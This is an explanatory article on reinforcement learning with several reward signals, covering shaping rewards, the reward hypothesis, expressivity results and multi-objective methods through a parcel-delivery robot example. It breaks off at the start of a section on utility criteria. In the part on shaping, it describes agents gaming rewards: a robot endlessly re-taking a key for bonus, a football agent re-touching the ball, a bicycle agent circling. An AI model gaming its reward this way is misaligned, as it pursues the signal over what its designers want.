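# Multiple reward signals and subgoal rewards in reinforcement learning

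## What a reward is, and six ways of having several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after trying a move. The program is not given a list of correct moves, but over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that brought higher totals. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robot arms and industrial processes, and more recently to the later stages of training large language models.

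In the textbook case, the program receives one number at each step. Designers often supply several. They may have more than one goal, or a goal reached so rarely that the program needs intermediate rewards along the way, or they may want the same program to do different jobs at different times. All of these numbers are called rewards, but they work quite differently.

### The basic vocabulary

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. One example is a robot that delivers parcels to street lockers in a town with a north and a south district. The lockers open only with a key kept in the depot, so the robot has to fetch the key before it can deliver anything. Its battery can run low, and it can hit people on the pavement.

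A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, whether it has the key, which parcels it carries, how much charge it has left and who is nearby. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as driving to the next junction, taking the key, opening a locker or recharging. A *policy* is the rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. After every action the agent receives a reward, say 10 for a parcel in a north locker, 6 for one in a south locker and 0 for anything else. A reward that is a single number is called a *scalar reward*.

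Together these pieces make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \beta)$, consisting of the states, the actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the reward function $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. (Most of the machine-learning literature writes $\gamma$ for the discount factor, as do the formulas below.) "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that affects those probabilities. If it recorded only the robot's location, standing at a locker with the key and standing there without it would count as the same state, even though the door opens only with the key.

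The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a north delivery on the third step contributes $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The *state value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Values under the best possible policy satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

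$$V^{\star}(s) = \max_a \{\, r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^{\star}(s') \mid s, a] \,\}$$

Suppose the robot stands in the depot with the key. One step takes it to either district, and one more puts a parcel in the locker and ends the shift. The road south is always open. On one day in five roadworks close the road north, and the shift then ends with nothing delivered. Driving south has an action value of $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. Driving north has $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2$, so north is the better choice and 7.2 is the value of the state. One step earlier, before the robot takes the key, the value is $0.9 \times 7.2 = 6.48$. Taking the key earns no reward at all, yet its action value is 6.48, because of what it leads to. (If roadworks closed the north road every second day, driving north would fall to 4.5 and the best policy would go south.)

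That calculation used the odds of roadworks, which a learning agent usually does not know. *Q-learning* estimates action values from experience instead. After each step it moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \right)$$

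If all estimates start at zero and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first north delivery raises the estimate for opening the north locker to 5. The second trip raises the estimate for driving north to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 2.25$, and the third raises the estimate for taking the key. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with tunable parameters, now usually a neural network. The method runs the policy, compares each action's result with a baseline, and shifts the parameters so that actions that did better than the baseline become more probable and the others less probable. The difference between an action's result and the baseline is the *advantage*.

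In these standard forms, both methods need a single number to work with. Researchers disagree about the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single number can express every goal.

### Six arrangements

Suppose the company wants parcels delivered in both districts and nobody hurt, but has not decided how to weigh these goals against each other. The designer can let the environment return a *reward vector*, a list with one number each for north parcels, south parcels and collisions (as a negative count). Over a shift, one policy might average (5, 1, 0) and another (3, 3, 0). The first delivers more parcels in the north and the second more in the south, so neither is better on every measure. To choose between them, someone has to supply a *utility function*, a rule that turns the list into one number, and customers in the two districts would probably supply different ones.

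A designer can also split a reward into parts that are added together, and fix their relative values in advance, say 10 for a north parcel, −1 for a unit of electricity and −100 for a collision. The agent maximises the total, so a step that delivers a north parcel and uses one unit of electricity has a reward of 9. Keeping the 10 and the −1 apart as separate *reward components* doesn't change the goal, but it lets separate learners predict each part, and lets an engineer see whether the robot took a detour to save power or to avoid a crowd.

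Having the key is a *subgoal*, an intermediate state on the way to the final one. If the robot rarely delivers anything early in training, a designer might add a bonus of 2 for taking the key. This bonus goes into the same total as the rewards for parcels, and the agent weighs it against them.

A designer can also keep the key's reward out of that total. One learner practises only fetching the key and receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds. Another learner chooses which skill to use next and receives reward only for the task itself, here the parcels. The 1 is a *pseudo-reward* because it trains the skill but is not counted in the task's return.

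An agent computes an *intrinsic reward* from its own experience. For example, the robot's program might implement a crude form of curiosity by adding a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a street, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with *extrinsic* reward, which comes from outside the agent and relates directly to the task. It describes training on a weighted sum of the two as common practice.

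Finally, the company may use the robot for different jobs. On Monday it delivers parcels in the north, on Tuesday it collects empty crates in the south, and each job has its own reward. Only one reward applies at a time, so nobody has to decide how many crates a parcel is worth. The streets are the same on both days, and the designer wants what the robot learns on Monday to help it on Tuesday.

The table compares the six ways of having several rewards. The last column needs explaining because a policy usually receives no reward once training stops, though a reward can still be used to measure how well the robot does.

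| Arrangement | For the robot | Who sets it | Does it change what counts as success? | Does it remain after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward vector | North parcels, south parcels, collisions | The designer, on behalf of the people whose ends they are | Yes: each entry is part of success | Yes, as separate measures |
| One reward in added parts | Parcels, electricity and collisions at fixed rates | The designer | No: the total is the same with or without the split | The total does; the split is optional |
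| Subgoal bonus | 2 for taking the key | The designer | It should not, but it can change which policy scores best in training | No |
| Pseudo-reward | 1 to the key-fetching learner | The designer, or a program that picks subgoals | Only within the subtask | No, though the skill does |
| Intrinsic reward | A bonus for rarely visited streets | The agent's program, by a rule the designer chose | Usually not | Usually not |
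| Different rewards for different tasks | Parcels on Monday, crates on Tuesday | Whoever assigns the task | Yes: each task has its own success | Yes, for the task in hand |

### What is wanted, and what only helps

The answers in the middle column differ because the components serve different purposes. Some reward ends, which are the outcomes the designer wants. Others are aids, included only because they help the agent learn faster, or learn at all. A parcel in a locker and an unhurt pedestrian are ends. The bonus for the key, the pseudo-reward and the reward for unfamiliar streets are aids.

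In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the additive case, in which the agent trains on $R + F$, the task's own reward plus an auxiliary term, but its performance is judged on $R$ alone. A reward added in this way is a *shaping reward*. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) draws a slightly different distinction. The agent maximises an inner objective, the expected discounted sum of shaped rewards. The outer objective is a score for a whole run, such as whether the task succeeded, and the agent's training never uses it. On this second view even $R$ is open to question, since a designer wrote it too. For example, a collision penalty triggered by a bumper switch misses a cyclist who swerved into a hedge to avoid being hit. Calling a component an end therefore describes its purpose without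 implying that it serves that purpose well.

Designers add aids because task rewards can be hard to learn from. Bahrpeyma notes that they are often sparse, arriving only after a long sequence of actions, or so delayed that the agent cannot easily tell which action earned them. On a finer map of the town, a first delivery might take twelve correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time. An agent acting at random makes that exact run about once in 17 million attempts. If the key comes after the sixth choice, the agent gets that far about once in 4,096 attempts. A real town has many routes to the same door, so the odds are better than this, but designers add the bonus because a random agent reaches the key far more often than it completes a delivery.

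The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the rewards, so it cannot distinguish the part that was meant as help. In the simple town, adding the reward of 2 for taking the key gives fetching the key and driving north an expected return of $2 + 6.48 = 8.48$. But if the shift has no time limit and the robot can also hang the key back on its hook and take it again, one step for each, it can collect 2 at every second step forever. That return is $2 / (1 - 0.81)$, or about 10.5, so the policy with the highest return repeats this cycle and never leaves the depot.

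*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same warning, using the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received shaping reward for progress and learned to ride in circles collecting it instead of going to the goal. Under certain conditions, shaping rewards avoid this problem if they are built from a potential function, which gives each state a score.

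In these cases, the designer can still check against the original reward. The robot in the depot has a high total but has delivered no parcels, and anyone who looks at $R$ will notice. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it, for instance with a model that predicts how customers would rate each delivery. If that model replaces the parcel count, the designer needs another measure, such as ratings from real customers, to find out whether the robot performs well.

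A rough test for telling ends from aids is to imagine two finished robots that differ only in the component in question. If one collects the key bonus and delivers its parcels, and the other delivers the same parcels without the key because somebody left the lockers open, the company has no reason to care about the difference, so the key bonus is an aid. If one of them knocked a man down on the way, the company does have a reason to care, so not hitting people is an end.

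We can't apply the test to the battery without knowing more about the company. Suppose the robot loses 5 for every step it takes with less than 20 per cent charge. If running the battery low wears it out and replacements are expensive, the penalty reflects a real cost, and a robot that delivers the same parcels with less wear is a better robot. If wear is negligible and the company cares only about parcels, the parcel reward already includes the loss from an empty battery, because a stranded robot delivers nothing. In that case, the penalty only gives the agent an earlier signal.

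The same learned behaviour can be right under one reading of the penalty and wrong under the other. Suppose one north parcel remains, two steps away, and the robot, at 15 per cent charge, has a 95 per cent chance of reaching it. Going to the charger instead ends the shift and earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the delivery brings 9.5 in expected parcel reward and 10 in penalties, so the agent learns to give up the parcel. That is the right decision if each low-charge step really does 5 worth of damage, but if the penalty was only an aid to learning, training has made the robot give up a delivery the company would have wanted. The penalty may also serve both purposes, with 1 for wear and 4 to speed up learning. The delivery is then worth $9.5 - 2 = 7.5$ to the company and −0.5 to the agent, which receives only the total penalty of 5 and cannot tell how it is divided.

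## Whether one number can express every goal

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can write any goal as a scalar reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*: whatever we mean by goals and purposes, we can think of it as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. For the delivery company, this implies that there is some way to reward the robot at each step so that whenever the company prefers one way of running a shift to another, the preferred one has the higher expected total, and ways it values equally have equal totals.

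In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a different claim, that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, serves the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it may have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote this example at length in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

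The pebble example is about what an agent might learn while pursuing one goal, and the reward hypothesis is about whether a designer can express every goal as a reward. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. The pebble collector might become very clever even if nobody could write "treat both districts fairly" as a scalar reward, and the company's robot might learn nothing from a number that expresses the company's goal perfectly.

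### What counts as expressing a goal

The reward hypothesis is nearly trivial if it only requires the desired policy to have the highest return. If the company already knows what the robot should do in every state, it can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does that and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, grant that a suitable reward exists for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must also rank the other policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. If the robot may end up with its fiftieth-best policy, for example, the reward has to rank that policy above the fifty-first.

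Most of the results below also concern *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and perhaps the state that follows. For example, a reward of 10 for each north parcel is Markov. If the reward is withheld when the previous parcel also went north, it is Markov only if the state includes where the previous parcel went.

### Five premises and a theorem

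In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. Because chance plays a part, the preferences also cover lotteries over histories, such as a four-in-five chance of a north delivery and a one-in-five chance of an empty shift. A company prefers one policy to another if it prefers the lottery the first policy produces at every length of history from some point on. The preferences must satisfy five axioms.

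*Completeness* means that the company can compare any two lotteries. It may be indifferent between five north parcels and three parcels in each district, but it must have a view. If somebody adds a parcel to one of these shifts, an indifferent company will then prefer that shift, while a company with no view may still have none.

*Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. If the company prefers a fast shift to a cheap one, a cheap one to a quiet one, and a quiet one to a fast one, no set of numbers can match those preferences.

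Under *independence*, an event that has the same probability and the same result under both options should not change which option is preferred. Suppose the company prefers a north delivery to a south delivery, and then learns that a flat tyre will ruin one shift in five wherever the robot goes. The company should still prefer north.

*Continuity* requires that if the company prefers a north delivery to a south one, and a south one to nothing, it must be indifferent between a guaranteed south delivery and some gamble between a north delivery and nothing. If north, south and nothing are worth 10, 6 and 0, that gamble has a 0.6 chance of a north delivery.

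John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when the expected value of some utility function $u$ ranks all the lotteries in order of preference. Here $u$ takes a whole history as input, rather than a list of rewards, so it gives the company one number per shift. A learning agent needs one number per step, and a further axiom is needed to guarantee that a Markov reward can provide it.

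Bowling and colleagues call that axiom *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns what happens to a comparison between two futures, $A$ and $B$, when the same step $t$ comes before both. They state it as indifference between two lotteries:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} A$$

Here $t \cdot A$ is step $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on $t$. Taking the utility of both sides and rearranging gives something easier to read:

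$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,(u(A) - u(B))$$

An earlier step may shrink the gap in value between two futures, but it must shrink every gap by the same factor and can't reverse any of them. For example, if the step is a wait at a crossing and $\gamma(t) = 0.9$, the wait shrinks the gap between a north and a south delivery from 4 to 3.6, and the gap between a south delivery and an empty shift from 6 to 5.4.

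The reward function now takes two lines. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of a history that contains only step $t$. Putting any history $h$ in place of $A$ and the empty history in place of $B$ gives $u(t \cdot h) - r(t) = \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, or

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual return, built up one step at a time as in the depot example, except that the discount can differ from step to step. This allows a discount of 0 at the end of an episode.

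The theorem also holds in the other direction, so any reward and discount of this form produce preferences that satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues therefore show that rejecting the reward hypothesis requires a reasonable goal that violates one of the axioms, but they neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

### Average limits and strict priorities

Suppose the company wants the robot to be as fast as possible, provided that its average safety score is at least 0. We can write each outcome as (speed, safety). Under this rule, (1, 0) beats (10, −1), which is faster but breaks the limit. Now suppose we mix each of them half-and-half with (0, 1), a shift in which the robot is slow and very careful.

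| Outcome | On its own | Mixed half-and-half with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Meets the limit, speed 1 | (0.5, 0.5): meets the limit, speed 0.5 |
| (10, −1) | Breaks the limit | (5, 0): meets the limit, speed 5 |

After mixing, the company prefers the option that includes (10, −1). This violates independence, because both options were mixed with the same thing. Researchers call problems of this kind *constrained Markov decision processes*, and engineers use them routinely.

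Bowling and colleagues argue for giving up the rule rather than the axiom, because the rule can make preferences change partway through a plan. The company could toss a coin each morning and plan a reckless shift, (10, −1), on heads and a careful one, (0, 1), on tails. This plan averages (5, 0) and is the best available. But once the coin lands heads, the reckless shift has an average safety of −1, which breaks the limit, so under the rule the company should switch to (1, 0). Its preference about what to do after heads has changed, even though it has learned nothing new about the shifts. Bowling and colleagues think it is much harder to defend this change than to reject independence in the abstract.

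The company can reply that the limit always applied to the average over all mornings, including those with tails, so the robot has no reason to recalculate after heads. This reply is coherent, but it makes the right action after heads depend on what the robot would have done after tails. A sum of the rewards the robot actually receives does not contain that information.

A strict "safety first" order breaks continuity instead. Suppose the company ranks three shifts from best to worst: ten north parcels with nobody hurt, one north parcel with nobody hurt, and no parcels with somebody hurt. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst shifts that the company likes exactly as much as the middle one. But if safety has absolute priority, any chance of an injury, however small, makes the gamble worse than the middle shift, and with no chance of injury the gamble is just the best shift,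 so no gamble is equal to the middle one.

A very large penalty for injury approximates a strict order that puts safety first, but does not match it. With a reward of 10 for a north parcel and −1,000,000 for an injury, the robot would accept any injury risk below about 1 in 11,000 in exchange for nine more parcels. A strict order, however, would keep the robot in the depot, because every trip on a public pavement carries some risk of injury. A company that sends the robot out has therefore accepted some rate of exchange between injuries and deliveries, even if it prefers not to state it.

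### Goals that depend on more than the present step

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues looked for counterexamples in particular environments. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (runs of states and actions). For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their counterexamples, which Bowling and colleagues call the steady-state type, involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose the company accepts only a policy that would stop at a level crossing on a road the robot never takes. A policy that wouldn't stop there produces the same histories, and therefore the same return, so no reward can distinguish the two. As Bowling and colleagues point out, this goal fails before the axioms apply, because it ranks policies by something other than the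 histories they produce. This loss doesn't seem serious. A company that cares about the level crossing presumably thinks the robot might get there one day, and can add that possibility to the training environment.

In the entailment counterexample, the robot passes two junctions and reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. The company accepts left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ the discounted rewards at the second. The acceptable policies have returns of $L_1 + R_2$ and $R_1 + L_2$, and the unacceptable ones have $L_1 + L_2$ and $R_1 + R_2$. Each pair of returns has the same sum, $L_1 + R_1 + L_2 + R_2$, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. The goal violates the temporal γ-indifference axiom because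 the first turn reverses the company's preference about the second.

Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient test that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but random sets aren't goals that people hold, so these shares don't measure how often a real designer would find that no suitable reward exists.

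A designer can also fail to find a suitable reward because they don't know where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to where it started. In any one town, the company could list the dead ends and penalise the robot for entering them. But no single list is right for every town, and listing the dead ends in advance requires knowing much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

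### Several objectives and one reward

Skalse and Abate proved the most direct result about multiple objectives. They consider an agent with several Markov rewards and a rule that ranks policies using their expected returns on those rewards. If a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, gives the same ranking as the rule, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. Every expected return is therefore linear in those visit counts, so a single return that depends only on the returns for the original rewards must be a linear combination of them.

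Suppose the company judges a policy by whichever district it serves worse. Three policies average (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) parcels in north and south, so the company prefers (3, 3). With weights $w_N$ and $w_S$, preferring (3, 3) to (5, 1) requires $w_S > w_N$, and preferring it to (1, 5) requires $w_N > w_S$, so no weights satisfy both conditions. Skalse and Abate show that no weights can express strict priority orders, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one return subject to a limit on another, apart from degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets.

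Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about risk. Suppose the company values a shift at the square root of its total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. At the start of the shift, the company prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, because $\sqrt{5}$ is about 2.24 and half of $\sqrt{11}$ is about 1.66. If the robot has already earned 100, the company prefers the gamble, which has an expected value of about 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the certain 5. The right choice depends on the total so far, and a Markov reward can't depend on that total unless the state records it. For a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, they show that none of the standard risk-averse utility functions corresponds to a Markov reward.

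Even when the company only wants to add up its objectives, the best policy may have to change with time if the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) showed this, in a result that Skalse and Abate summarise. Suppose the company uses a discount factor of 0.5 per step for delivery fees and 0.9 for customer goodwill, and at some locker the robot can earn either 10 in fees or 3 in goodwill. If the robot gets there at once, the fees are worth more, but if it gets there after three steps, the fees are worth 1.25 and the goodwill about 2.19. The best action at the same locker therefore depends on when the robot arrives.

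Miura (2022) used a reward vector and treated a policy as acceptable if its return on every entry reaches a set minimum. Skalse and Abate report that this approach is strictly more expressive than a scalar Markov reward. In the example with two junctions, suppose one entry counts left turns, the other counts right turns, and a policy must make at least one of each. Ignoring discounting, this admits exactly the two acceptable policies, which no scalar Markov reward could single out.

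Vectors with minimums also can't express every goal, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note when describing Miura's work in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. If two policies both reach every minimum, so does any policy whose returns lie halfway between theirs. Minimums on parcel counts therefore can't express the requirement of a company that would accept a robot specialising in the north, or one specialising in the south, but not one that splits its time evenly.

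Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, pair by pair, by which rankings of policies each could express. Two of their results apply to more than Markov rewards. Suppose the company wants the robot to follow a particular route with a probability of at least one half, and doesn't care how much higher the probability is. No way of scoring whole trajectories can express this goal, because any score that favours the route makes a higher probability better. They also found that some strict priority orders can't be reproduced by giving each policy a single number.

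Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method they compared is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with present techniques. For example, a vector of expected returns, combined by an arbitrary function, can express any objective that assigns a number to the probability distribution over trajectories a policy produces. But their construction needs one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 40,000 reward functions for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions.

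### The case for vectors

Silver and his co-authors argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for multiple objectives are specialised cases. In reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation, but object that a weighted sum can't favour every reasonable compromise between objectives or represent a strict priority order. They also argue that methods for vector rewards are more general, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Skalse and Abate's results support them on what a scalar reward can express, at least where the agent receives a fixed Markov reward.

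They also argue that vectors make an agent more adaptable. Suppose the robot was trained on a total reward of 10 for each north parcel and 6 for each south parcel, minus the cost of electricity, and the company then changes the prices. If the robot recorded only totals, it may be unable to work out how much of each came from parcels and how much from electricity. With separate entries, it can calculate the new totals at once, and if it also learned policies for other prices during training, it may already have a good one for the new prices. This is an advantage, but it doesn't count against the reward hypothesis, because the company's goal at any given moment may still be a weighted sum.

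The remaining argument is biological. Vamplew and colleagues grant that evolution selects only for reproduction, but the animals it produced have hunger, thirst, pain and a need for company, each with its own signals. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Some brain regions do seem to compare values in something like a common currency, but the relative values change with the animal's state, so food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one.

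The biological evidence is evidence against a sum with fixed weights. It is weaker evidence against scalar reward in general, because the state can include the animal's hunger, and the reward for food can then depend on it. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on one number might develop internal rewards of its own, as evolved animals did. They reply that when designers can specify several rewards directly, doing so is more practical than waiting for an agent to discover them.

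### The defence of a single reward

Defenders of scalar reward can argue that the robot settles the trade-off whenever it chooses between a route that favours the north and one that serves both districts equally, even if nobody specified how much service to one district is worth relative to the other. On this view, keeping the objectives in separate entries of a vector only postpones the decision.

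This argument is incomplete. The company with a limit on average safety also settles every choice, but no scalar reward reproduces its choices. To conclude that a single utility function describes the robot's choices because it must choose, the defender has to add that a rational company's preferences satisfy independence and continuity. The coin toss example supports independence, and the example of the robot that never leaves the depot supports continuity. Neither is a proof, but anyone who keeps an average limit or a strict priority as a fundamental goal has to accept the consequences described above.

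The defender can also let the reward depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues observe that completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are then enough for a scalar reward. After history $h$, the reward for step $t$ is the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and over a shift these changes add up to the utility of the shift. For example, suppose the company values a shift by the number of parcels in the worse-served district. After three north parcels and two south ones, another south parcel would earn 1 and another north parcel would earn 0. If the state includes both counts, this reward is Markov again.

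| Goal | Premise it breaks | What to add to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite turns at two junctions | Temporal γ-indifference | The first turn |
| Fees and goodwill with different discounts | Temporal γ-indifference | The number of steps taken |
| The square root of a shift's total | Temporal γ-indifference | The total so far |
| Top speed with an average safety limit | Independence | Nothing is enough |
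| Safety strictly first | Continuity | Nothing is enough |
| Correct behaviour in a place the robot never reaches | Ranking policies by their histories | Nothing is enough |

This kind of memory is small when the goal requires remembering only a turn or a running total. It becomes impractically large if the goal depends on the entire past, since 20 steps with four possible actions each allow about a trillion action sequences. Abel and colleagues restricted their study to Markov rewards partly for this reason.

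The mathematical disagreements mostly disappear once everyone specifies what the state includes and what counts as expressing a goal. Silver and his co-authors wrote that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences, which is true for the square-root company if the state includes the total so far. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can't represent such preferences, and that is true if the state leaves the total out. We can't determine from the theorems whether a goal that violates independence is legitimate or confused. Subramani and colleagues raise that question about their own examples, and it belongs to the theory of rational choice.

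Much of the disagreement between Vamplew et al. and Silver et al. is about engineering: how much the state should record, who sets the weights, and how often the weights will change.

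## Reward vectors and when to combine them

A company that changes its prices every month, or has not agreed on any yet, can train the robot without combining its objectives. The usual model is a *multi-objective Markov decision process*. It differs from an ordinary one only in that the reward function returns a reward vector. A policy's value is then a vector too, the expected discounted sum of the reward vectors:

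$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Suppose a shift lasts ten steps, the company counts parcels in the north and south separately and without discounting, and the robot can follow four policies. Under policy A, it stays in the north and delivers one parcel at every step, for (10, 0). Under policy C, it does the same in the south, for (0, 10). Under policy B, it delivers four parcels in the north, spends two steps crossing town and delivers four in the south, for (4, 4). Under policy D, it makes six deliveries to shared lockers on the boundary, where each parcel counts as half for each district, for (3, 3).

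A policy *Pareto-dominates* another if its value is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. In the example, B dominates D. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, which here contains A, B and C. If an extra parcel in either district always makes the company better off, the company can discard D without knowing anything else about its preferences. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) regard this assumption as minimal and find it hard to think of a natural utility function that violates it.

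The company may not need the whole front. A *coverage set* contains at least one best policy for every utility function the company might have. If the utility function must be a weighted sum, a smaller set, called a *convex coverage set*, is usually enough. With a weight of $w$ for the north and $1 - w$ for the south, A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1 - w)$ and B scores 4. For any $w$, at least one of A and C scores 5 or more, so B is never the best policy, and A and C form a convex coverage set.

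### One policy or several

The number of policies the company needs depends on when someone can compare the objectives. If the company knows its utility function before training, one policy is enough.

Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for a set of policies. In the first, the weights become known only after training. Their example is a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution and has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Planning afresh every day may take too long, but the operator can compute the set in advance and pick the best policy for that day's price. In the second, nobody ever specifies the weights. For instance, a new train line might spoil a view, and committee members might disagree about its value. They will probably find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to agree on how many minutes of travel time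 the view is worth.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues' *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds three more situations. An agent can ask the user about their preferences while it learns, and finish with a single policy. It needs to learn a set of policies if preferences change while the system is in use, or if the user wants to review the chosen policy before running it. A review can also reveal a missing objective. In the guide's example, a city trains a traffic controller with pollution as one objective, sees on a map that pollution is high around a school, and adds a separate objective for sensitive areas.

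An engineer often picks some weights, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the weights until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this procedure stops at the first acceptable policy, so nobody learns what else was possible. It also leaves the engineer to make a trade-off that may be someone else's decision, such as that of a government that manages a reservoir. As evidence, they compare two studies that aimed to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results, while the later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. The comparison covers only one application, and trying more scalar rewards might also have helped.

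Finding a set of policies takes more computation than finding a single policy, so the size of the set matters. Roijers and colleagues derive the set from what is known about the utility function and whether the policy may choose actions at random, while some researchers assume that the Pareto front is the right set.

| Utility function | May the policy choose at random? | If one policy is needed | If a set is needed |
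|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum | Makes no difference | One that looks only at the current state | A convex coverage set |
| Any increasing function | Yes | Possibly a random mixture of such policies | A convex coverage set, plus mixtures of its members |
| Any increasing function | No | Possibly one that also depends on time or past rewards | One policy for each point on the Pareto front |

Random mixtures can fill the gaps between policies. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift and follows A on heads and C on tails, its average total is (5, 5), which dominates B. More generally, mixing members of a convex coverage set can produce every average on the Pareto front. The company therefore needs to compute the full front only if it wants a set, its utility function may be nonlinear, and it rules out random choice, as people sometimes do. Patients would probably object to a coin toss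 between medicines, and Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining the lake.

A deterministic policy may have to depend on time as well as the state. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). A deterministic policy that depends only on the state can't alternate, because the state never changes.

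*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that deriving the set from the utility function requires a function that somebody can write down in advance. Roijers and colleagues leave the function implicit in the user's final choice, but if they know only that it is increasing, they are making the same assumption that underlies the Pareto front.

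### Applying utility to averages, shifts or steps

If the utility function is nonlinear, the company also has to decide what to apply it to. Researchers use three criteria:

$$\text{SER:}\quad u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right)$$

$$\text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right)\right]$$

$$\text{RSR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t u(\mathbf{r}_t)\right]$$

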